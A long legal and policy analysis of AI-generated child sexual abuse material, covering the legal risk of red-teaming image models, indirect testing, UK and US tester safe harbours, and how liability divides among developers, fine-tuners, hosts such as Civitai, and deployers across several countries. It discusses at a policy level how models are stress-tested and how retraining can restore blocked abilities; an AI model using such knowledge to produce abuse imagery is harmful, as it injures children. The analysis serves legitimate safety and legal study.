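Uploaded files need a separate check. Anthropic, whose Claude models did not generate images at the time, told Thorn that it had found and reported 859 instances of CSAM in users' uploads. Some companies avoid the problem by restricting what a product can do. Civitai, which hosts other people's models and runs some of them for users, told Thorn that users could not upload pictures for those models to alter. A company that lets anyone edit a stranger's photograph, as X did with its "Edit Image" button, needs stronger filters than one that doesn't.

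Provenance labels, which record that a picture is AI-generated, can save the police time, though they do not prevent abuse. Portnoff and Simpson warn that users can remove labels stored as metadata. Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic and Mistral AI had not yet checked how well their labels resisted deliberate removal.

An open-weight developer has to take its precautions before release. It may be able to erase a concept, such as what a child looks like, from a finished model by retraining it. When Thiel described this technique in early 2024, he did not know whether users could reverse it.

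### Why testing may be a crime

Software developers commonly test safeguards by red teaming, in which people attack a system as an adversary would. Such testing is lawful for most dangers, but a tester who gets an image model to produce CSAM may have produced or possessed an illegal image, and federal law has no general exception for research. Meta told Thorn that even attempting to create CSAM is illegal, including to test or train a safety system.

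A tester's legal risk depends on what the image shows. An obscene image of a fictional child falls under section 1466A, and the tester's good motive does not make it less obscene. If the image shows a real child, the tester can be charged with possessing it even if he never meant to distribute it. The defence for people with fewer than three images is of little use to a team running thousands of tests. A tester who gets such an image by accident is safer, because he did not knowingly produce it and can report it at once. But it is harder to call the result an accident when the test was well designed to find the model's weaknesses.

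No American prosecutor appears to have charged a good-faith tester, and a jury might not convict one. Companies still have reason to worry, because the penalties are severe and few engineers would risk being accused of a child sex offence. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) cites a colleague of Portnoff's at Thorn, who said the organisation would do more red teaming itself if the law were clearer. Thorn has to send some work to partners with permission to handle CSAM and wait for their answers.

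Pfefferkorn wrote about the subject again in the New York Times in January 2026, during the Grok scandal. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* quotes her argument that current laws do not "correctly distinguish" well-intentioned testers from malicious users, and that this scares companies away from testing.

Besides legal obstacles, *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (Portnoff, 2025) lists a lack of standard test data and of methods that work on a large scale. Changing the law would not by itself solve those problems.

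### Indirect tests

Companies instead test for things that are lawful to produce. They can check whether a model refuses a forbidden request, or whether a filter catches the request before the model generates anything. They can also test whether the model can depict children and, separately, whether it can depict adult nudity. Thorn treats having both abilities as a sign that the model can combine them.

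Google told Thorn that it had written more than 19,000 test prompts on child safety, covering text, images, video and audio, and had evaluated over 700,000 responses in 2024. It tests only "to the extent legally permissible". Meta tests under the same limit and looks for violations close to CSAM, but believes its testing is highly effective. These figures and assurances don't show how often either company's models would have produced CSAM.

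Indirect tests can also mislead developers. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, described an experiment to Mithani in which her team filtered out about 94% of the training images showing a particular concept, such as children. The model could still draw a child wearing glasses. A developer that had removed most pictures of children could therefore be wrong to assume that its model could no longer generate them.

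A court should not call a company careless for refusing to commit a crime, but this excuse covers only tests that would themselves be illegal. CSAM laws did not prevent xAI from testing whether Grok would undress a consenting adult in a photograph, or put a clothed child in swimwear. Either test could have revealed the problem that users found within days. The excuse is stronger for a company that ran every lawful test and missed a weakness that only an illegal one would have exposed.

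### Britain's authorised testers

British law created the same difficulty. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Home Office minister Lord Hanson (2025) wrote that the law blocked companies from testing for CSAM or exposed them to significant legal risk, so developers could not tell when their safeguards had failed. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 therefore lets ministers make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to specified offences.

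The government first proposed this only for CSAM. In November 2025 it added extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent, and extended the child-abuse part to cover text, such as advice on grooming. According to the government's factsheet on the Act, ministers will also be able to let organisations possess the CSA image-generators that the Act otherwise bans. An authorised laboratory could then study the models offenders use, and testing mainstream products is no substitute for that.

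Ministers said in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) that Parliament has to approve the regulations and that testers will work under strict conditions. A government memorandum published by UK Parliament raises the possibility of a new offence, punishable only by a fine, for authorised testers who seriously breach those conditions. Prosecutors would then not have to choose between ignoring the breach and prosecuting a researcher as a sex offender.

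The Act does not authorise anyone to test, so the scheme's usefulness depends on whom ministers authorise and how quickly they decide. A developer that updates its model every few weeks would need an authorisation that covers later versions. If only large companies and government bodies qualify, small developers will have to either pay one of them to test their models or keep using indirect methods.

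### American proposals

Unlike Britain, Arkansas does not require testers to get permission. Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1877* (2025), signed that April, exempts "adversarial testing conducted in good faith" from the state's ban on realistic AI-generated CSAM. The testing must take place in a controlled environment and in collaboration with an AI developer. The exception protects an "interactive computer service", a term used in Section 230, so an independent researcher may not qualify. The exception also does not protect anyone from federal prosecution.

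Only Congress can remove that risk permanently. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that a narrow federal safe harbour, meaning immunity for people who meet set conditions, would do the most good. The Justice Department could instead publish a letter promising not to prosecute responsible testers. It did something similar in 2022 for security researchers who break into computer systems in good faith. The president could also issue an executive order, but a later administration could withdraw the letter or the order. Neither would bind state prosecutors or stop a victim from suing under section 2255 if a test image showed her. The department could also make private agreements with individual companies, though Pfefferkorn doubts that this would work for the whole industry.

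The main bill in Congress, the PROACTIV AI Data Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, write a voluntary framework for finding, removing and reporting known CSAM in training data. Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced the bill in July 2025, and it does not appear to have advanced since. According to congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*, companies that followed the framework would be immune from civil claims, except for intentional wrongdoing or serious negligence. This would reduce companies' incentive to avoid checking their training data, but it would not let anyone test what a model produces.

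In an April 2026 document, OpenAI asked the states for safe harbours covering safety research and red teaming, and asked federal policymakers to protect tests that involve images. It also asked the states to make clear that a user who tries to generate CSAM is guilty even if the model refuses. These two requests to the states need to go together, because if a state adopted the rule on attempts without a safe harbour, a tester could be guilty of an attempt even when the model refused.

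### The risk of abuse

Some critics fear that offenders would pose as safety researchers to make CSAM with impunity. This is a serious objection to a broad exception, because an offender can easily claim good intentions. Pfefferkorn proposes protecting only a company's employees and contractors. A legislature could also require testers to register beforehand, log every test, work on secured machines and destroy the images afterwards. These conditions are safer than relying on good faith alone, because investigators can check them without judging the tester's intentions. The legislature could also bar testers from using photographs of real children, since a computer-generated face would usually serve the same purpose.

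Congress has considered narrow protection of this kind for other companies that have to handle CSAM. *Record* (congress.wiki, 2026) describes a Senate bill that would limit the liability of companies that store CSAM for the police.

Limiting immunity to employees and contractors would exclude independent researchers, who may be more willing to publish embarrassing results. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that none of seven leading developers fully protected outside researchers who tested its systems. The British approach is better for independent researchers, at least in principle, because ministers can authorise people whom no company would hire.

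A safe harbour could give a company immunity for making a test image without excusing it for releasing a model that failed the test, despite the objection Pfefferkorn has also heard in Congress that it would help big technology companies that deserve punishment. The test results could be used against the company, because they would show what it knew before release. Under the German study's analysis, a provider that knew its safeguards were out of date and released the model anyway would be closer to having accepted the crime. A company might therefore prefer not to test even if testing were legal. For that reason, a safe harbour would work best alongside a duty to test, such as the one Australia imposes on high-impact generators.

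## How responsibility divides between developers, fine-tuners, hosts and deployers

Testing is mainly a job for the developer that trains a model, but several other parties may stand between that developer and an illegal image. A hobbyist may have retrained the model, a website may have distributed the new version, and a start-up may have built an app on it. Three questions do most of the work in dividing responsibility among them:

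- Who gave the model the ability to make the image? This affects whose conduct caused the harm and whose product was defective.
- Who could foresee the misuse? Negligence depends on this, and so does conditional intent in Germany.
- Who could still prevent it? Only a party with some remaining control can monitor users, correct a fault or remove a file.

The answer is often a different party each time, as it was with one of the most widely used image models.

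### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Runway, an AI company in New York, published Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in October 2022. Stability AI, which had paid for the computing power to train the model, asked Hugging Face to take it down, calling the release a leak of its intellectual property. A Hugging Face employee relayed the request in a public thread (julien-c, in *Legal issue(s)*), where Runway's chief executive denied any breach and thanked Stability AI for its "compute donation". Stability AI then withdrew the request.

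Stability AI can therefore truthfully say that it did not release this version, but it had considered misuse. Daniel Jeffries, then its chief information officer, wrote that month that the company was slowing down because regulators and the public wanted it to do more to stop illegal uses.

Runway foresaw some misuse of its model but left others to prevent it. The model's documentation acknowledged that the training data, drawn from LAION-5B, contained adult material, and advised against using the model in a product without further safety measures. The licence prohibited using it to exploit or harm minors. A separate filter checked finished images for sexual content, but it ran on the user's computer, so Runway could not stop users from turning it off.

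It is less clear whether Runway could have foreseen CSAM in the training data, because the Stanford study that found it appeared 14 months later. However, *Study shows AI image-generators are being trained on explicit photos of children* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) reports that Google had already decided in 2022 not to release an image model built on a LAION dataset after an audit found pornography and racist slurs in the dataset. The reported findings did not include CSAM, but Google's decision shows that a developer could inspect such data before release and change its plans.

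After the Stanford study, each organisation had a reason to place responsibility elsewhere. Common Crawl, whose archive of web pages supplied much of LAION's data, said that filtering was LAION's job. Stability AI said it hosted only filtered versions. The model stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports more than six million downloads in a single month. This figure does not measure the number of users, because automated systems often download the same file repeatedly.

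Runway removed the model on 29 August 2024, days after a researcher asked why it was still available. The company called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Other users soon put copies back on Hugging Face. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection had already told O'Brien and Hadero that the model could not be taken back.

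Before then, either Runway or Hugging Face could have stopped new downloads from the official page. Under the approach in the German study on providers' criminal liability, the model's safeguards would be assessed at each download, so Runway's position would have worsened the longer it left the page up. Hugging Face had much the same control over the page as Runway and, after December 2023, much the same information.

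### Civitai and the liability of hosts

Civitai also offered Stable Diffusion 1.5 and hundreds of models derived from it. When IEEE Spectrum asked why, the company said it did not know what data had been used to train the model and would remove it only if there was evidence of misuse. That was a weak answer eight months after a widely reported study, particularly from a company that had signed the Safety by Design principles. The answer was stronger legally, because knowing that a dataset contained illegal pictures is not the same as knowing that a model trained on it is illegal.

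Civitai's liability depends on whether it is hosting a model or running one. When it hosts a model that someone else uploaded, it can invoke the protections for hosts in Section 230, the EU's Digital Services Act and the British ban on CSA image-generators. When it runs a model for a paying user, it is a deployer, and its own servers produce the image.

Civitai also does something that falls between these two activities: it lets users offer rewards, or "bounties", for material they want. Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in* reports that researchers at Stanford and Indiana universities found that most bounties sought small add-on files that teach a model to make something new. The researchers also found files for sale designed for deepfake pornography, which Civitai bans.

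In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that a host loses its protection if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge of, or control over, what users offer, for instance by helping to promote their listings. A victim could argue that a site that connects buyers with makers of such files does more than store them. Civitai could answer that its software handles every bounty the same way and that no employee read this one.

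Payment companies have changed Civitai's rules faster than any court. In spring 2025, under pressure from them, the site banned several kinds of extreme content and stopped people earning money from images of real people (404 Media's *Civitai Is Banning AI Generated Incest and Diapers*). It still lost its card processor, and from 23 May users could no longer pay by card for "Buzz", the site's currency for generating images (404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*). Civitai then banned models designed to reproduce a real person's likeness, citing the payment companies and new laws in America and Europe (404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*).

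That last rule protects children whose photographs are online. But card processors have commercial reasons to avoid sexual content, much of which is lawful. Nobody can appeal their decisions as they could a regulator's.

Civitai blocked British visitors from 24 July 2025. It blamed the Online Safety Act's age checks, risk assessments and personal liability for staff in a notice reproduced in a forum post titled *Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository*. Ofcom (2025) still keeps sites that have blocked British users on a watchlist. A host that wants to readmit those users will also have to consider the stronger measures against CSAM described in Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026).

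A ban by one host has limited effect if another accepts the same files. Users copied 5,000 of the models Civitai had banned and uploaded them to Hugging Face, its larger rival, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn suggested to O'Brien and Hadero that hosts could share hashes of abusive models, as they already do for abuse images. Shared hashes would catch exact copies like these but not slightly altered versions.

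Australia already requires hosts to enforce their own terms against uploaders. An IEEE Spectrum article argues that the law should go further and make hosts remove any model "capable of producing CSAM", which would cover most general image models. A duty to remove only models trained on abuse images or advertised for making them would be easier to apply.

### When a modifier takes over the developer's duties

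Under the EU's AI Act, a person who modifies a general-purpose model can become responsible for it as its provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Freshfields, a law firm, says that a fine-tuner who cannot find out or estimate the original figure should use a third of 10^23 operations, or a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk.

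Few people will reach those thresholds. If a model took 3 × 10^23 operations to train, a hobbyist whose graphics card performs 10^14 operations a second would need about 32 years to pass one third of that. Yet a few hours of retraining can enable a model to produce sexual images that it previously could not.

The rule makes more sense for the duties it was written for, which concern technical documentation and copyright. It does not decide who has to prevent CSAM. The documentation and copyright duties may not apply to a model like Stable Diffusion 1.5, because the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* sets the threshold at 10^23 training operations, and published figures for the model's training time suggest that it used fewer.

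The AI Act's ban on systems that generate CSAM applies to whoever supplies a finished AI system. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that the original developer keeps the duties attached to the model, while a company that builds the model into a product takes on those attached to the system. The ban therefore applies to a start-up that supplies such a product, even if it did not train the model.

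### The revised Product Liability Directive

A second EU law, the revised Product Liability Directive, determines who pays compensation. It covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for EU countries to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). A victim has to prove that a product was defective and caused her damage, but not that anyone was careless.

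The directive settles that software is a product. Its preamble, which Lexaris reproduces, says this applies whether the software runs on a device or over the internet, and that a provider of an AI system is a manufacturer. It excludes information and "mere source code". A court would have good reason to reject any argument by a developer that a file of model weights is only information, because the weights determine what the software does.

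Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market, also counts as its manufacturer. Where product-safety law sets no test of its own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. DataGuidance notes that software changes can also qualify. Retraining a landscape generator to make pornography would very likely be a substantial modification, even if it took little computing power.

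A victim can still try to hold the original developer responsible. Under the directive, a modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it, and the victim could argue that an open licence does this by permitting anyone to modify the model. The developer would reply that general permission is not consent to a particular change. If a court accepted the victim's argument, a commercial developer that released a model openly would be liable for versions it had never seen.

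The EU Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial. It is therefore uncertain whether the exemption covers a company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services. It is also uncertain for a company whose licence forbids certain uses, because the directive describes open-source software as "freely" usable. If a commercial company builds an exempt model into its product, that company is liable for the model's defects instead of the model's original supplier.

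The directive covers only some of the harm that morphed images cause. It compensates damage to psychological health only if the damage is medically recognised, so a girl with a diagnosed anxiety disorder could claim, while one who was humiliated but not ill might have to rely on other national laws. The supplier could argue that a product need only be safe for reasonably foreseeable use, and that a deliberate crime is not such a use. That argument is weak for an app that invites people to upload photographs and sexualise them. If the victim proves a defect, the supplier must pay in full even though the user's crime contributed to the harm, and can only try to recover a share from the user.

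### One image and the parties behind it

Suppose a company releases a general image model for anyone to download. A hobbyist retrains it on pictures of consenting adults to make it better at producing pornography, then publishes the new version for free. A start-up runs that version on its own servers in an app that accepts photographs. A user uploads a picture of a 15-year-old girl, makes a realistic, sexually explicit image of her and sends it to his friends, which none of the three suppliers wanted.

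The user has committed a crime in all three countries. In the United States he has produced and distributed a morphed image of an identifiable minor, and in Britain he has made and distributed an indecent pseudo-photograph. In Germany he would be charged under section 184c of the Criminal Code, which covers children aged 14 to 17, because section 184b covers only those under 14. Section 184c has punished possession only where the content reproduces an actual event. If he had made the picture for himself and never shared it, he might have committed no offence under that section, in which case the suppliers could not have aided one. The AI Act's ban does not apply to him because he is a private user.

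The start-up faces the greatest legal risk of the suppliers, because its servers made the picture and it could have checked both the photograph and the result. An American prosecutor would still have to show that it acted knowingly. The girl could sue for negligence or defective design without proving knowledge, and Section 230 probably would not protect the start-up from her claim. Minnesota's law would make the start-up liable even if it was not at fault, provided the courts uphold the law.

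German prosecutors could charge the start-up's manager with aiding the user if the manager had accepted the risk. Weak filters in a pornography app might help to prove this. In Britain, the offence of supplying a nudification tool could apply unless the start-up took all reasonable steps to prevent users from making images without consent. The CSA image-generator offence would not apply, because nobody made or adapted the model for child abuse. In EU law, the start-up is a provider under the AI Act's ban and a manufacturer under the new directive.

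The hobbyist did more than anyone to make the model good at sexual images, but lost control of it when he published it. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues would hold him responsible ahead of the original developer in Germany because he was the last person to modify the model, though a prosecutor would still have to prove that he accepted the risk of crimes against children. An American prosecutor would have to meet a stricter test and prove that he intended to help, and a civil claimant would have to show that he was liable despite the decisions of both the start-up and the user. He is probably safe from the British nudification offence if his model generates invented people, but at much greater risk if he advertises it with pictures of real people.

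EU law places few duties on hobbyists. The new directive exempts them because they act outside any business, and the AI Act's rules on supplying systems also apply only to commercial activity. A hobbyist who made the decisive change therefore has fewer duties than a start-up that merely used it. This is defensible as a way of compensating victims, because a start-up can buy insurance and a hobbyist usually can't pay. But it gives hobbyists little reason to be careful, so criminal law has to deter them.

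The company that released the original model faces the lowest risk of prosecution. It did not seek the crime, which is normally enough to avoid criminal liability in the United States, and German prosecutors would struggle to make a case if its safeguards were up to date. Neither British offence fits a general model. An American victim could sue, arguing that the company should have expected people to retrain its model for pornography. The Tennessee plaintiffs make a similar argument against Stability AI, and the main difficulty for both is proving causation. In the EU, a victim's claim under the directive would depend on whether the release was commercial and whether the company had consented to the hobbyist's change. The AI Act's ban might not apply to the company, because the Act treats a model alone as a component that becomes a system only when other components, such as a user interface,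 are added.

### The same image from a hosted model

Now suppose the company never released the weights. The hobbyist retrains the model through the company's paid service, and the start-up's app sends every request to the company's servers.

The company can now inspect the hobbyist's training pictures and refuse to run his version. It can also check the girl's photograph, block the result or cut off the start-up. American prosecutors could argue that the company itself produced the image, but they would have to show that it did so knowingly. If the company learns of the image, it must report it to NCMEC. In Germany, its safeguards must be up to date whenever someone makes a request, not just on the day of a download.

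Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market, but not if the defect lies in software it still controls, including a missing update needed for safety. Under the AI Act's ban, the company would be expected to act on misuse it observes or others report, at least if it offers the model as a system in its own right.

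None of this relieves the start-up of responsibility, because it chose to accept photographs of strangers. It may also be the only one that knows who the user is, since the company may see only requests from one business customer. If the start-up notices a user uploading schoolgirls' pictures, or the company notices its filter failing on young faces, the other needs to know. Their contract can require them to share this information and settle which of them ultimately pays, but it can't limit the girl's claim against either.

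### Whether open-weight developers deserve a shield

When the company moved the model onto its own servers, it became liable in several ways it had previously avoided. This added liability could encourage developers to release weights and give up control, particularly if the law also shielded them from liability when they did.

Supporters of a liability shield can say that the law should not blame people for what they cannot prevent. They also value open models because scientists can study and alter them without asking the developer's permission, and small companies can build on them without paying a larger rival. Christoph Schuhmann, who founded LAION, told the Associated Press in 2023 that opening its dataset would help prevent a few powerful companies from controlling AI. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues accept that the current German rules might unintentionally criminalise researchers who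 share models, or burden start-ups with expensive moderation.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them to correct a mistake, as a carmaker can recall cars with faulty brakes, so it has more reason to look for mistakes before release. It has to consider everything that people will do with every copy, for as long as the copies last. The cost of this care is also spread over many downloads. If screening the data and testing the model cost $2 million and people downloaded it ten million times, that would be 20 cents a download.

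Care before release is less useful if a skilled person can retrain the model in an afternoon, but it still has some benefit because many offenders are not skilled. The complaints about Stable Diffusion 2 suggest that its restrictions worked. A developer can argue more persuasively that such care achieves little where equally capable open models already exist, since one more then adds little danger. The first developer to release a model that makes convincing video cannot rely on that argument.

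A complete shield would therefore protect carelessness at the one stage when a developer has full control. Strict liability for every later misuse would go too far the other way, because even a careful university laboratory could not bear the risk. A conditional shield would be fairer. To qualify, a developer would have to screen its training data, run the tests that the law allows, and withdraw its own copy once it learned of a serious fault. Two steps that Mojica-Hanke and colleagues recommend, releasing models in stages and using archives that can delete a file, could be added for photorealistic models. A developer that met these conditions would not be liable for what strangers later did with the model. Runway would have lost this protection in 2024, if it had qualified at release, because it left Stable Diffusion 1.5 on its page for eight months after the Stanford study.

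## How countries differ and how far their laws reach

A country that gave open-weight developers a conditional shield from liability could protect them only in its own courts. People elsewhere would download the same model, and their governments would decide which of its images were illegal. Almost every country bans sexual images of real children. Their laws differ on images of fictional children, drawings and private possession, largely because countries ban the images for different reasons.

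### Britain

Under British law, whether an image is illegal depends mainly on what it looks like. In 1994 Parliament extended its ban on indecent photographs of children to pseudo-photographs, and it is an offence to make, share or possess one. If the picture gives the impression that the person in it is a child, the courts treat it as showing a child.

Childlight's *Legal challenges in tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (2025), a five-country comparison by a research institute in Edinburgh, argues that the law is silent on children who do not exist and recommends stating expressly that it covers them. The gap is smaller than the paper suggests, because a court can apply the rule about the impression an image gives without knowing whether the child is real. Hugh Nelson received the first English sentence for AI-generated CSAM in 2024, 18 years for that and other offences,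 but his case did not settle the point because he had worked from photographs of real children.

The British term "indecent" is also broader than the American "sexually explicit conduct". A jury in Britain applies ordinary standards of propriety to the picture itself, so a sexualised image of a girl in a bikini could be illegal there even if it falls outside the US federal definition.

A separate offence, created in 2009, covers drawings, cartoons and other non-photographic images. The image must be pornographic and obscene, not just indecent, and must either focus on the child's genitals or anal region or show one of a list of sexual acts. Childlight points out that in England and Wales it is a crime to possess or share such an image but not to make one. People who make an image usually possess it too. Scotland bans neither making nor possessing these images, while Northern Ireland has the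 fullest coverage. The usual reason for banning them is that they may normalise abuse, though Childlight acknowledges that the research on this is not yet robust.

### Canada's exception for private creations

In *R. v. Sharpe* (2001), Canada's Supreme Court considered the same weak evidence as the American court did a year later, but reached a different conclusion. Robin Sharpe had challenged the ban on possessing child pornography. The court held that the ban covered imaginary children as well as real ones, and that Parliament needed only a reasoned fear of harm, not scientific proof that the material caused abuse.

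But the court created an exception for anything a person makes alone and keeps alone for personal use, such as a diary or a sketch. The court thought that punishing such material came too close to punishing private thoughts. The Criminal Code also has a defence for material that serves a legitimate purpose, such as art, and poses no undue risk of harm to children.

It is uncertain whether an AI-generated picture can qualify for the private-creation exception. Someone who uses a hosted model has a weak claim to have made the picture alone, because a company's servers produced it and may have kept a copy. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home has a stronger claim. A prosecutor could still argue that typing a prompt is not much like drawing, and that the model learned from other people's pictures, possibly including images of real abuse.

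*R. v. Larouche* (2023) did not resolve this. Steven Larouche pleaded guilty to making at least seven videos by putting children's faces onto the bodies in existing recordings, and a Quebec judge sentenced him to more than three years in prison. The judge believed it was Canada's first case of deepfake CSAM. Larouche had altered images of real children, so his case was very different from that of the solitary diarist the Supreme Court had in mind.

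Canada's Bill C-16 deals with a related problem, the sharing of intimate images without consent. Childlight was unsure whether the existing offence covered AI-generated images. In April 2026 members of Parliament amended the bill so that the offence would cover them, along with "nearly nude" images. They voted down a proposal to add sexualised or humiliating scenes, such as a person in a transparent swimsuit or covered in bruises, both of which users had asked Grok to generate.

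### The European Union's minimum

The EU's 2011 directive, which remains in force until its replacement takes effect, sets a minimum that every member country has to meet. The AI Act's ban uses the directive's definition of CSAM, which covers realistic images of invented children. Countries may also ban cartoons of child sexual abuse, but the directive doesn't require them to.

The directive also allows a country to exempt people who make realistic images for their own private use. The exemption applies only if there is no risk that the images will spread and the maker did not use pornographic material showing a real child, or someone who looks like one, to produce them.

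The second condition is a problem for image generators because the data used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion included some CSAM. If training counts as using that material to produce the image, a person who ran one of those models would lose the exemption because of something he probably did not know. A court could avoid this by considering only what the user put into the software. A person who uses a hosted model may also fail the first condition, because the provider may store the picture and its staff may see it.

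### Australia and Japan

Australia has one of the broadest definitions of child abuse material. Federal law covers a "representation" of a person who appears to be under 18, in a sexual pose or act, if reasonable people would find it offensive. In *McEwen v Simmons* (2008), a New South Wales judge upheld a man's conviction over pornographic cartoons of children from *The Simpsons*. He accepted that a cartoon character could be a "person", reasoning partly that such pictures might increase demand for material involving real abuse.

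Childlight reports that courts in Victoria and Tasmania have sentenced people for making child sexual abuse material with generative AI. It found no Australian or New Zealand case against a developer or a holder of training data, and no pending reform that would make them criminally liable. A broad legal definition of such material therefore does not by itself lead to cases against the companies.

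Japan's 1999 law protects only real children, defined as people under 18, so it does not cover wholly synthetic images or sexual manga. When the legislature banned private possession of child sexual abuse images for sexual purposes in 2014, publishers and cartoonists successfully opposed extending the law to drawings, which they said would restrict artistic expression.

In 2020, Japan's Supreme Court ruled on realistic nude computer graphics that an artist had made from decades-old photographs of girls. It held that the images were child pornography because they depicted real children, even though the girls had since grown up. It is less clear how the ruling applies to a morphed image in which only the face is real. Wholly synthetic images can still break Japan's general ban on distributing obscene material, but that ban does not cover private possession.

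The table gives the position for images of children who do not exist.

| Place | Photorealistic, wholly synthetic | Drawings and cartoons | Private possession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Illegal if indecent | Illegal to possess or share if pornographic and obscene, except that Scotland does not ban possession | Illegal for both kinds, with the same Scottish exception |
| Canada | Illegal, subject to a defence for art and similar purposes | Illegal, with the same defence | Illegal, except for material a person made alone and keeps alone |
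| EU minimum (2011 directive) | Countries must ban it | Countries may choose | Countries may exempt a maker's own realistic images, on conditions |
| Australia | Illegal if offensive to reasonable people | Same test | Illegal |
| Japan | Outside the child pornography law; sharing may be obscenity | Same | Legal |
| United States | Illegal to make or share if obscene; otherwise probably protected | Illegal to make or share if obscene; otherwise protected | Obscene images protected at home in the Seventh Circuit; unsettled elsewhere |

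### What the treaties require

Four treaties might have removed these differences. They agree on real children, but leave countries considerable freedom over invented ones.

More than 170 countries have joined the Optional Protocol to the Convention on the Rights of the Child, adopted by the United Nations in 2000. It defines child pornography as "any representation, by whatever means" of a child in real or simulated sexual activity, or of a child's sexual parts for primarily sexual purposes. This could include a drawing, although governments disagree about whether "a child" must be a real one. Countries that have joined must ban production and distribution, but they have to ban possession only when it is for a purpose such as distribution or sale.

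The Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, expressly covers realistic sexual images of children who do not exist. But countries can opt out of that provision and the ban on possession. The United States accepted the rule on realistic images only as far as its Constitution allows. Japan also made a reservation.

The Council of Europe's Lanzarote Convention of 2007 lets countries reserve the right not to punish the production and possession of material consisting only of simulated representations or realistic images of a non-existent child, but they cannot use that reservation for distribution.

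The newest treaty, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, takes effect once 40 countries have ratified it. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, when image generators were already in wide use, but it lets a country limit its offence to material that shows an existing person. Negotiators left this choice to each country because they could not get every government to agree that images showing no real person should be a crime.

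None of the four treaties creates an offence of building or supplying an image generator. They require countries to punish people who aid the main offences, but the Budapest Convention requires this only where the helper intends the crime to happen. According to its official commentary, a service provider without criminal intent is not liable and has no duty to monitor content. A country that adopts the American rule on accessories therefore meets its obligations, and Germany goes further than required by punishing a provider who merely accepted the risk of a crime. The treaties also call for countries to make companies liable in some way, but a fine from a regulator can be enough.

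### How Germany can reach a foreign provider

A country's definition of CSAM matters to a foreign provider only if that country's criminal law applies to the provider. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues explain three grounds on which German criminal law can apply to a foreign provider.

Under section 9 of the German Criminal Code, a user commits his offence where he acts. Anyone who helps him commits the offence of assisting both where they give the help and where the user acts. If a developer in California releases a model and a man in Munich uses it to make CSAM, any crime the developer committed by assisting him took place partly in Munich, wherever the server is.

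Under Section 9, a developer working in Germany can also be guilty of assisting a user abroad, even if the user's conduct is legal where he lives. For example, a German company that knowingly helped a customer in Tokyo publish synthetic images could not rely on Japanese law as a defence.

The second ground is nationality. Section 7 can apply German law to conduct abroad if a German provides or uses the service and the conduct is also a crime where it happens. A German living in Japan would therefore be harder to prosecute for wholly synthetic images than one living in Australia.

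Section 6 is the broadest, because it lets Germany prosecute some offences against internationally protected interests wherever they happen and whoever commits them. For CSAM, it covers distribution and the related offences in the first two paragraphs of section 184b, but not possession, which is in the third. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues therefore overstate its reach a little when they conclude that German authorities could possibly prosecute any provider for CSAM offences. If an American used an American company's model to make a synthetic image and kept it to himself, section 6 would probably not apply to him or the company.

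German prosecutors can also decline to pursue crimes committed abroad, and they rarely have a good reason to take a case with no German victim, user or company. Even with a German user, they have to get the defendant into custody. Extradition normally requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries, so an American court might refuse to send an executive to Germany for accepting a risk that American law does not punish. This is much easier within the EU, because member countries acting on a European arrest warrant do not check whether serious CSAM offences are also crimes under their own law. An executive wanted in Germany could therefore be arrested on a trip to Spain.

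### The Paris investigation

The French investigation of X and Grok has tested how much of this power a country can use in practice. It began after Éric Bothorel, a member of the French parliament, complained in January 2025 that changes to X's algorithm had reduced the diversity of views on the network. In November 2025 prosecutors added Grok's posts denying the Holocaust to the investigation, and in January 2026 they added its sexual deepfakes, according to Hendrix (2026), *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X*.

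French criminal law suits a case against an AI developer. It treats an online offence against someone living in France as committed there. Its ban on child sexual abuse material covers any pornographic "image or representation" of a minor. France's highest court has applied the ban to a Japanese cartoon, so prosecutors do not need to prove that each child is real. French courts can also convict companies, which German courts cannot.

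Europol, the EU's police agency, was present when French police searched X's Paris offices in February 2026. Prosecutors called their approach "constructive" and said they aimed to make X comply with French law. They summoned Musk and Yaccarino as the people who had managed the platform. X denied wrongdoing and called the search staged.

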